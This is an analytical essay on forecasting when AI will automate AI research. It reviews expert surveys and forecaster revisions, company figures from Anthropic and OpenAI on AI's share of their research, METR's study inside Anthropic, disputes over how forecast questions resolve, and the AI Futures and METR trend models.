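Between the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI surveys, researchers' forecast date for AI being able to do all tasks moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. It had moved only one year in the previous six years. Their forecasts for 32 specific tasks changed by an average of only one year, and 11 of them moved later. ChatGPT's release between the surveys therefore seems to have changed researchers' general impression of AI more than their views of what it would do next.

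Metaculus's median forecast for AGI moved further. In 2020 it was about 50 years away, and by February 2026 it was 2033. In the last year of that period, however, the forecast date got later by two years.

Several well-known forecasters have revised their dates in the same direction at about the same times. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) collected repeated forecasts from people who used roughly similar definitions. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and others moved theirs later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. These people follow the same news, so their agreement about the direction is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

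The latest revisions have been large compared with the time left. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do had led him to lower the 80% time horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one. In August he gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

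LEAP's panellists have changed their views more slowly. In both summer 2025 and spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The second survey closed in May, before most of AI's major results in mathematics, so LEAP's dates may also be outdated.

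Researchers surveyed in 2023 would probably give a much earlier date than 2047 now, because they hadn't seen the progress since then. Continuing the trend is therefore a reasonable way to correct an old survey, but it isn't a good way to improve a current forecast. As FutureSearch points out, forecasters who can tell that they will move their date earlier next month should move it now. The reversals of 2025 and 2026 also show that trends in people's forecasts don't always last.

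### Disagreement within one group

Even researchers who answered the same question at the same time disagreed by decades. In the 2023 ESPAI, estimates of when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks ranged from 7 years away at the 15th percentile to 50 years away at the 85th, or from about 2030 to 2073. This 43-year range is much larger than the 12-year difference between Metaculus' two definitions or the 13-year difference between two annual surveys.

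Individual researchers were also very unsure, with median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance. A typical researcher's range was therefore about as wide as the spread between researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) likewise attributes about half of the variation in forecasts across all its questions to experts' own uncertainty and about half to their disagreement with one another.

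Researchers don't seem to know how much they disagree about the date. When AI Impacts asked them how much their view differed from a typical AI researcher's, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot".

Discussion doesn't reliably bring forecasts closer together. Over the four months of the 2022 tournament, the spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. There were only nine AI experts, so one or two of them could have caused the increase. The superforecasters may have converged because they learned from one another, or because they didn't want to be far from the group.

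METR's pilot study tested whether evidence could narrow the disagreement between superforecasters and experts. Participants imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters then raised their probability of a threefold speed-up from 8% to 18%, while the experts went from 20% to 20.5%. METR concludes that such a result would resolve most of the disagreement. The experts barely moved, either because they already expected AI to pass this test or because they didn't think passing it would make much difference.

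The groups also disagreed about what would follow if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The participating experts thought a threefold speed-up in AI progress more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical. There were only 18 participants, so the exact figures mean little. Still, some of them would disagree about how fast AI would progress even after agreeing that AI research was automated.

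## Measuring how much AI research is automated now

To score a forecast of automated AI research, we need to know how much of that research AI already does. The companies that employ the researchers hold nearly all the evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures about their own work, Google DeepMind reports whether its models have crossed certain thresholds, and in November 2026 METR published the results of eleven weeks inside Anthropic. The figures show rapid change, but they don't show how close the companies are to no longer needing human researchers.

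### Who writes the code and who leads the work

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest thing to count. In May 2026, Anthropic put Claude's share of its code at more than 80%, counting only lines that it had merged into production and could trace to Claude. This count was cautious because the tracing has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. The company's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates included scripts and experimental code. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes its figure from a securities filing. If the filing used the broader count, part of the rise since May comes from the change in method.

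The share of code written by Claude is already close to its maximum, so it can't measure much further automation. If it rose from 90% to 99%, the share written by people would fall from 10% to 1%, but people might still choose every experiment.

Anthropic therefore also estimates how much of the work Claude leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of the year.

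The 26% figure is closer than the share of code to what forecasters want to know, but Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. A model rating a record of someone's work may attribute to Claude a decision that the researcher made earlier, in a conversation that isn't in the record. Such errors would distort an extrapolation most if they grew over time, for example because Claude's part of the record got longer.

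Anthropic has also tested Claude's research judgment. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. It chose the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model from November 2025, and 64% of the time for the best from April 2026.

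These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On 127 others, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. The test doesn't measure how often researchers choose badly, so it can't show how often Claude would beat them overall. If they choose badly a quarter of the time, the better model would win about 31% of all decisions (0.25 × 64% + 0.75 × 20%). The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments.

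### Asking staff, and timing them

Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain in a March 2026 poll of 130 people. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. According to Redwood Research, a true fourfold gain would mean that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, without AI. Redwood's author thinks it very unlikely that Anthropic has reached that point.

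In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found worse problems with an earlier staff survey. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it based that conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests.

Staff may also answer honestly but report a different quantity from the one a survey is meant to measure. In a survey of people who use AI at work, METR (2026) asked separately about speed, meaning how much less time a task takes, and value, meaning how much more useful work gets done. These can differ greatly. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work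 that nobody would otherwise have done. The speed gain was huge, but the gain in value was whatever the fixes were worth, presumably less than four years of an engineer's time.

A randomized trial doesn't rely on people's impressions. METR had experienced open-source developers do some tasks with AI and some without. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a later round (METR, 2026), developers from the first study took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, but neither reduction was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true speed-up could be much higher among the developers and tasks missing from the experiment. Such trials become less reliable as AI becomes more useful, because the people who benefit most from AI are the least likely to agree to do some of their work without it.

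### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the most thorough outside study so far. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

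METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
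|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Range that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 |

The confidence interval doesn't include uncertainty about the method of analysis, which is one of the largest sources of doubt. The lowest result from the other methods was 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration.

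The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz reports that an earlier estimate by Anthropic was about 1.7, and that adding newer internal models raised it to 1.9. Someone who looked only at the released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace. Outsiders who track public benchmarks may therefore notice an acceleration months after it begins.

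METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores indicated, in which case recent progress looks faster than it was and 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case their scores are a poor guide and don't undermine the 1.9 figure.

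According to AP's (2026) summary of the finding, Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks, which do not include choosing a research direction.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration applies only to the current pace. METR thought other causes had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration.

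Companies also use computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that counting it brings AI's share below 50%. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, a company has good reason to buy more computing power to test them. He uses a model from Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45

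Suppose AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company doubles its computing power for experiments to match. Progress also doubles, but the extra labour accounts for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If METR's 80% includes both effects, AI labour accounts for 0.55 × 80%, or 44%. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.3 times as fast, compared with 1.7 times if the full 80% is due to AI.

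The disagreement is partly about what "due to AI" means. The 80% figure may be right if Anthropic bought the extra computing power only because AI had made its researchers more productive, since without AI it would have had neither the productivity nor the chips. If it would have bought the chips anyway, the lower share is right. The difference matters for forecasting because AI labour can grow as fast as the models improve, while a company has to wait for chips, buildings and electricity.

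### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the study. METR could publish its overall conclusions, and could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is plausible, since a rival could use details of what makes research faster.

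METR found the hidden evidence more informative than what it could publish. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

The most important redaction for forecasters may be the analysis of bottlenecks. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, and some forecasters moved their dates earlier after the study. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding, so outsiders can't check which bottlenecks METR considered or how it ruled them out.

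### Thresholds that companies judge for themselves

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). The company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were too easy for its newest models.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

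The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. But a forecasting question on whether Anthropic would report a doubling by August would have resolved "no", and everyone who had forecast 90% would have received a Brier score of 0.81. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from METR's study and Anthropic's safety policy that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR itself said only that it was plausible that the July models had crossed the early warning threshold.

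Google DeepMind publishes less. It has one threshold for automating AI research and another for accelerating it, and its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon marks both as "not reached". In October 2026, FutureSearch, a company that makes forecasts with AI, judged that Google was still well short of the thresholds at which it would raise an alert. It gave a 31% chance that Google would report crossing one before the end of 2027. A yes-or-no threshold doesn't show progress until it is crossed, and the 31% depends partly on what Google chooses to report.

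Crossing a safety threshold can oblige a company to add costly protections, so it has a reason to find that it hasn't crossed yet. But reaching a product goal on schedule is good publicity, so companies are tempted to declare success early.

### Did OpenAI build a research intern?

OpenAI's goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026 is the best test so far of how forecasts about automating AI research resolve, because the deadline has passed and OpenAI has published its evidence, yet people still disagree about whether it met the goal. FutureSearch gave the announcement a 43% chance of meeting a strictly worded version of the goal.

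Descriptions of OpenAI's research intern had varied from the start. In October 2025, Sam Altman predicted an "intern-level" research assistant, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Arnett, 2026) described the plan in March as "an autonomous AI research intern". In September, OpenAI defined the intern as a system that works "under human direction", but the question FutureSearch considered required an "autonomous" one.

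| Words | OpenAI's evidence | Does the system qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| "can carry out" | Success rates rose from January to July | Yes, if succeeding some of the time is enough |
| "well-defined research tasks" | Agents write code, monitor runs and fix technical problems | Yes |
| "under human direction" | People set priorities and judge the results | Yes, and an AI that needed constant help would too |
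| "a few days" | Over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks needed a person to intervene | Unclear, since a few days is much longer |
| "autonomous" | The same figure | Probably not |

The strict definition depends mainly on the word "autonomous", and OpenAI's on the phrase "under human direction". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) also stresses that the tasks are well-defined and take days, not months. The word "can" in OpenAI's definition is just as important because it sets no minimum success rate. A system that finished one three-day task in ten would arguably meet it.

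Most of OpenAI's other figures measure how much its researchers use AI. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. This ratio measures running time, so it would halve if the agents did the same work twice as fast. It also counts failed attempts and, as eWeek points out, doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace.

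A drop in requests for technical help at OpenAI may be better evidence, though it is more modest. Researchers now post fewer requests on one of the company's main internal help channels, and one team stopped holding office hours because so few people came. Nobody set up the channel to measure automation, and the researchers had no reason to stop asking for help unless they were getting it elsewhere. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the questions. This is good evidence that AI can do the work of a technical support desk, but that falls some way short of doing an intern's job.

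The dispute over wording can matter more to a forecaster's score than any judgment about AI. Suppose someone had correctly foreseen everything OpenAI would build and announce, and had therefore forecast 90%. With a 43% chance of a "yes", their expected Brier score is

0.43 × 0.01 + 0.57 × 0.81 = 0.47

Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would score 0.25. A forecaster who reads the question carefully should multiply the probability of an announcement by the probability that the judge would accept it. If those are 90% and 43%, the right forecast is about 39%, even for someone who has no doubts about the technology.

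OpenAI's goal for March 2028 will raise the same problem unless someone settles the wording first. A better question might be whether the AI can complete at least 20 of 40 research projects with no human help after the first instructions. Outsiders would draw the projects at random from OpenAI's plans, and each project would be one that takes a skilled researcher a month. People would then argue about whether the AI completed each project, rather than about what one adjective means. Luck would still matter, since an AI that succeeds on 40% of such projects would pass about one time in eight.

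### A list of the tasks

If a company automates 90% of its coding, we still don't know what fraction of its research that represents. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) tries to fix this by listing the tasks that make up AI research. It is named after O\*NET, a database that economists use to study about 1,000 American jobs. The O\*NET entry closest to an AI researcher includes tasks that are too vague to measure, such as analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software.

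Epoch AI lists more than 60 tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. It rates how automated each task is.

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, without changing how people work |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person drives |
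| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, with a person supervising |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Forecasters usually take automated AI research to require a 5 on every task that matters. Anthropic's claim that Claude "led" 26% of the work sounds closer to a 4.

Epoch AI admits that the ratings are subjective, and their average could mislead. If AI scored 5 on 55 of 60 tasks and 1 on the other five, the average would be 4.7, but people would still do nearly all of the work on those five. If those five included choosing experiments, research would be far from automated. The number of tasks still rated below 5 would be a better statistic to follow.

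The list could also be incomplete or out of date. Some human tasks, such as writing memos for colleagues, may disappear if AI systems can share information in other ways. AI might also make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which the list would not include.

OpenAI has used Epoch AI's categories to sort the text its agents write. High-level planning was a tiny share of that text, but this is weak evidence that people still do the planning. A decision about which experiment to run may take one paragraph, while the code for it may take thousands of lines. Even if AI made every decision in the company, planning would probably remain a small share of what the agents write. Counting how many decisions people make or overrule would avoid this problem.

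### Letting a panel decide

A forecasting organisation can appoint people to judge the outcome later instead of writing a perfect definition in advance. LEAP does this when it asks whether most of its panel will agree that AGI exists. A panel can deal with cases that nobody foresaw when writing the question, such as an AI that does every task on Epoch AI's list but needs a person to restart it each morning.

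Adding judges makes a majority vote more reliable only if the judges make different mistakes. If each of nine judges has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If all nine read the same company announcement and are misled in the same way, the majority is no more reliable than one judge.

Access therefore matters more than the size of the panel. METR's team at Anthropic worked rather like a small panel with unusually good access. Even so, most but not all of the staff involved held its headline view. Experts can still disagree when they share an employer and much of their evidence. When Kwa calculated how much more productive Anthropic's researchers had become, he noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

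It would be best to appoint the judges before the deadline, give them access like METR's, and publish their individual votes. If the vote were five to four, readers would know not to make much of a forecaster's score on that question. The judges should also have no stake in the answer, which rules out the company and anyone who has published a predicted date. That might leave few people who know enough to judge.

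### Evidence that both sides expect

Better measurements may not settle the argument between people who expect automation to keep accelerating and people who expect it to stall. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, convened researchers, forecasters and policy experts from both camps. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that each side could explain almost any result in a way that fit its own view.

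For example, AI was then bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress may see this as a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expect fast progress can blame the software connecting the AI to the computer and predict that performance will jump once someone improves it. Similarly, if AI takes over more tasks each year, those who expect fast progress will see the start of a feedback loop, and those who expect slow progress will reply that the easy tasks came first.

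Anthropic's experience since then shows the same pattern. Claude wrote code faster than people could review it, which is the kind of bottleneck the slow side predicts. Anthropic then had Claude review code too, which is how the fast side expects AI to remove bottlenecks. In a test on past changes, Claude's reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website, and the slow side can point to the bugs they would have missed.

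Toner and colleagues describe four ways automation could go. In the first, AI speeds up research, which improves AI, and progress explodes. In the second, the same loop fizzles out even as AI does more and more of the work, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. In the third, AI automates some tasks completely, but the remaining tasks limit overall progress. In the fourth, new kinds of work that only people can do keep appearing.

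A simple formula shows why today's speed-ups can't tell the first possibility from the third. If AI makes a fraction a of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job gets faster by

1 ÷ (1 − a + a/s)

Amdahl's law, which engineers first used for computers, describes how much automating part of the work speeds up the whole. If AI does half the work ten times as fast, the work as a whole goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, the speed-up would only reach 2. If AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, then in this simple model at most 59% of the work can still go at the old speed. A 1.7-fold speed-up is consistent with a company where the work people still do will always keep the speed-up below 2, and also with one where AI will do everything by 2028.

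A speed-up of 10 would be more informative, because it would mean that at most 10% of the work was still going at the old speed. But that evidence would come rather late, so the table shows what the two sides should expect from evidence that might arrive sooner.

| Indicator | If automation runs to completion | If it stalls | Tells them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code AI writes | Nears 100% | Nears 100% | No |
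| Hours of work that agents do | Keep rising | Keep rising | No |
| Scores on tests with clear goals | Near the maximum | Near the maximum | No |
| Jobs for research engineers | Fall | May fall | Barely |
| Human interventions in long, vaguely defined projects | Fall towards zero | Level off | Yes |
| New research tasks that only people can do | Become rare | Keep appearing | Yes |
| Experiments that AI chooses, as a share of computing power | Nears 100% | Stays low | Yes |

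Companies mostly publish figures like those in the first three rows. The last three are harder to collect, and publishing the final one might reveal commercial secrets. But that figure would be hard to fake, because a company that lets AI choose how to spend billions of dollars' worth of computing time must trust its judgment.

METR measured the pace of progress, which distinguishes an explosion in progress from a fizzle but doesn't show how much of the research is automated. AI could do nearly all the research in either case, so a slowdown in benchmark scores wouldn't show that a forecast of automation by 2030 had failed.

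Toner and colleagues also rank the work of AI research in levels, from engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and having ideas, to setting strategy at the top. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and they warn that evidence about those levels may appear only shortly before full automation. Their partial solution is to measure how long AI takes to move from each level to the next.

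In April 2026 Anthropic published a result that may belong on the third rung. It gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents proposed and ran their own experiments for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and closed 97% of the gap. But people had chosen the problem and the way to score it, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Both sides could have predicted that an AI would do well on a problem with a clear score, but they would disagree about whether AI can soon choose the problem itself.

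## Models that calculate a date from trends

To calculate a date from these measurements, a forecaster has to decide how a trend will continue and what level it must reach. The AI Futures Project does this with a model that has 33 parameters, or adjustable numbers, and METR has published a simpler model with eight. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier three times in 2026. It made the last of these changes mainly because AI seemed to be speeding up research by an amount that was very unlikely under its own model.

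### Extending a single trend

The simplest calculation uses the time horizon. It needs the current horizon, the time the horizon takes to double, and the horizon that an Automated Coder would need:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo thought that the horizon was doubling every four months and that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one year, or about 2,000 working hours. METR's figure for the best model that month was 3.1 hours. Growing from 3.1 to 2,000 hours is about a 645-fold increase, which takes 9.3 doublings, or 37 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2029. The table shows how that date changes when one number is changed at a time.

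| Change | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2029 |
| Current horizon twice as long | January 2029 |
| Current horizon half as long | September 2029 |
| Required horizon of one month | March 2028 |
| Required horizon of three years | December 2029 |
| Required horizon of 100 years | August 2031 |
| Doubling time of 4.5 months | October 2029 |
| Doubling time of 5.5 months | July 2030 |
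| Doubling time of 7 months | September 2031 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | May 2028 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | January 2031 |

The date is much less sensitive to errors in the two horizons than to errors in the doubling time. Halving or doubling either horizon moves the date by one doubling time, which is four months here. Requiring a horizon of a hundred years instead of one adds only a little over two years. Each extra month of doubling time delays the date by about nine months, because it applies to all 9.3 doublings.

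The current horizon still adds a lot of uncertainty, though, because it is hard to measure. METR has few very long tasks, and for many of them it has guessed how long a person would take. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is about 12 times the bottom, which is 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months at Kokotajlo's pace. Cotra had forecast in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and within weeks the estimate for Opus 4.6 was half that.

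The last two rows of the table show what happens if the doubling time itself changes. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the Automated Coder arrives a year earlier, and the horizon becomes infinite in August 2029. An infinite horizon could describe an AI that can keep a project going for as long as people can. But there is little evidence that the doubling time keeps shrinking. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. These figures are consistent with either a continuing decrease or a single change to a faster, steady pace.

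According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, changing one parameter in the AI Futures Model can move its forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

### Inside the AI Futures Model

The model starts with estimates of how much computing power and how many human researchers the leading AI company will have each year. It combines computing power with the efficiency of the company's software to get effective compute, the measure that METR used in its pilot study. It then uses the time-horizon trend to work out how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. The forecast date depends on how fast the company reaches that level.

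In the model, the share of coding tasks done by AI rises along an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105%. The limit is above 100% because the authors think AI will eventually be able to do all the coding, and a curve that levelled off at 100% would never quite get there. METR calls the exact number "somewhat arbitrary".

As coding is automated, AI and human coders together produce more experiments, which improve the software. Better software raises effective compute, which automates more of the coding. Since August 2026, the model has also required the company to train a new AI before it benefits from better software, which makes the very fastest takeoffs less likely.

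The computing power available for experiments limits this loop, but nobody knows by how much. The model's 90% range for the pace of research with unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times the normal pace. At the low end, even an Automated Coder could at most double the speed of research, and SAR could come much later. A company short of computing power could divert some from its paying customers, but only once. It could also choose better experiments, so the model treats research taste as a separate skill that improves as AI gets more effective compute.

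To get a timeline, each author gives a range for every parameter. A computer repeatedly picks a value from each range and runs the model, and the resulting dates form a distribution. The authors then adjust this distribution by hand. In August, for example, Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

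These are the three authors' adjusted dates for the Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues published in August.

| Forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three forecasters used the same model and discussed the same evidence. Their 10% dates are within five months of one another, but their 90% dates span 40 years. The model makes it easier to see which assumptions they disagree about, but they still disagree.

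### Extrapolating uplift instead

By August the authors thought that relying on the time horizon had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

The horizon on METR's tests may also be a poor guide to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would delay the date by about 20 months at Kokotajlo's pace. But Naam finds that the gap is growing. If so, the horizon for real work is doubling more slowly than the horizon on tests, and a model can't correct for that by requiring a longer but fixed horizon.

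The authors therefore added two other methods, and they prefer the one based on coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so (uplift − 1) measures what AI adds. The simple version of this method assumes that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19:

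5 months × log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 21 months

This gives May 2028.

| Change | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is now 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is now 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Threshold of 32 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |

The threshold is less of a problem here than it is for the horizon. It is 32 in the full model, and using that number adds less than four months to the forecast. But the starting point is much less certain. METR's trial with software developers gives an uplift of 1.04, which METR thinks underestimates the benefit, and Anthropic's staff survey gives an uplift of 4. The resulting dates are more than two and a half years apart.

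The doubling time also depends heavily on the uplift estimates that Anthropic's staff reported. These rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so (uplift − 1) grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later figure reflected Claude Mythos Preview, which was above the long-term trend in Anthropic's benchmark scores. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

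The other new method uses revenue. The leading company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the authors guess how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weak evidence, because he chose the numbers for all three. The authors say they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift calculation before he chose his own uplift parameters.

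### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa built METR's model in about 15 hours and published it in February 2026. He wanted something easier to understand than the AI Futures Model and less sensitive to the time horizon. It consists of two equations:

growth in S per year = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

S is software efficiency, C is computing power, L is the number of human researchers and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so if AI can do three quarters of all tasks, each remaining task gets four times as many people. The constants α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, and β sets how quickly new improvements get harder to find. In the second equation, C × S is effective compute, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and σ is an S-shaped curve that stays between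 0 and 1. The constant v sets how quickly automation rises as AI improves.

A rough version of the calculation needs only the second equation. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026. At the midpoint, 37.5%, the odds that AI can do a task are 0.6 (37.5 ÷ 62.5). At 99% automation the odds are 99, or 165 times higher. With the middle of Kwa's range for v, raising the odds that much requires about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. Software was improving fivefold a year and computing power was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that rate, the increase would take 5.7 years, and AI would reach 99% automation in September 2031.

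The full model gives a later median date, in 2032, because improvements get harder to find and because computing power and staff grow more slowly after 2029. Together these effects outweigh the extra progress from automation.

METR's date is much later than Kokotajlo's, and much of the difference comes from METR's higher threshold. In METR's model, the uplift to research labour is 1 ÷ (1 − f), where f is the fraction of tasks automated, so 99% automation means an uplift of 100. An uplift of 20, Kokotajlo's threshold for coding, requires only 95%. The rough calculation reaches 95% in November 2029, almost two years before it reaches 99%. The last few per cent take a long time because the curve flattens near the top.

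Kwa also tested how much each assumption affects the date. If improvements get harder to find much faster than he expects (β of 0.9), the date moves to about 2034. It moves past 2036 only if he also assumes slow automation, where effective compute must grow at least 37-fold to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

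That conclusion depends on assumptions outside the eight parameters. In the model, more effective compute always automates more of the remaining research. If choosing experiments needs something that today's methods can't provide, automation would level off well below 99%, and none of Kwa's ranges allows for that. Kwa wanted to run the model on the years before 2026, but AI automated hardly any research before 2025, so there is too little past data to test the assumption.

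### What the two models share

Both models extend past growth in computing power and staff, combine the result with software efficiency, and use an S-shaped curve to convert it into the share of work that is automated. In both, automation then speeds up further progress. Neither includes AI's effects on the wider economy, such as AI helping to build more chip factories. The table shows the main differences.

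| | AI Futures Model | METR's model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 33 | 8 |
| Basis for the automation curve | Time horizon, uplift or revenue | Share of tasks AI can do now, and how fast it rises |
| Can AI do all the coding? | Yes, eventually | No, the share only approaches 100% |
| Faster-than-exponential growth in abilities | Possible | Ruled out |
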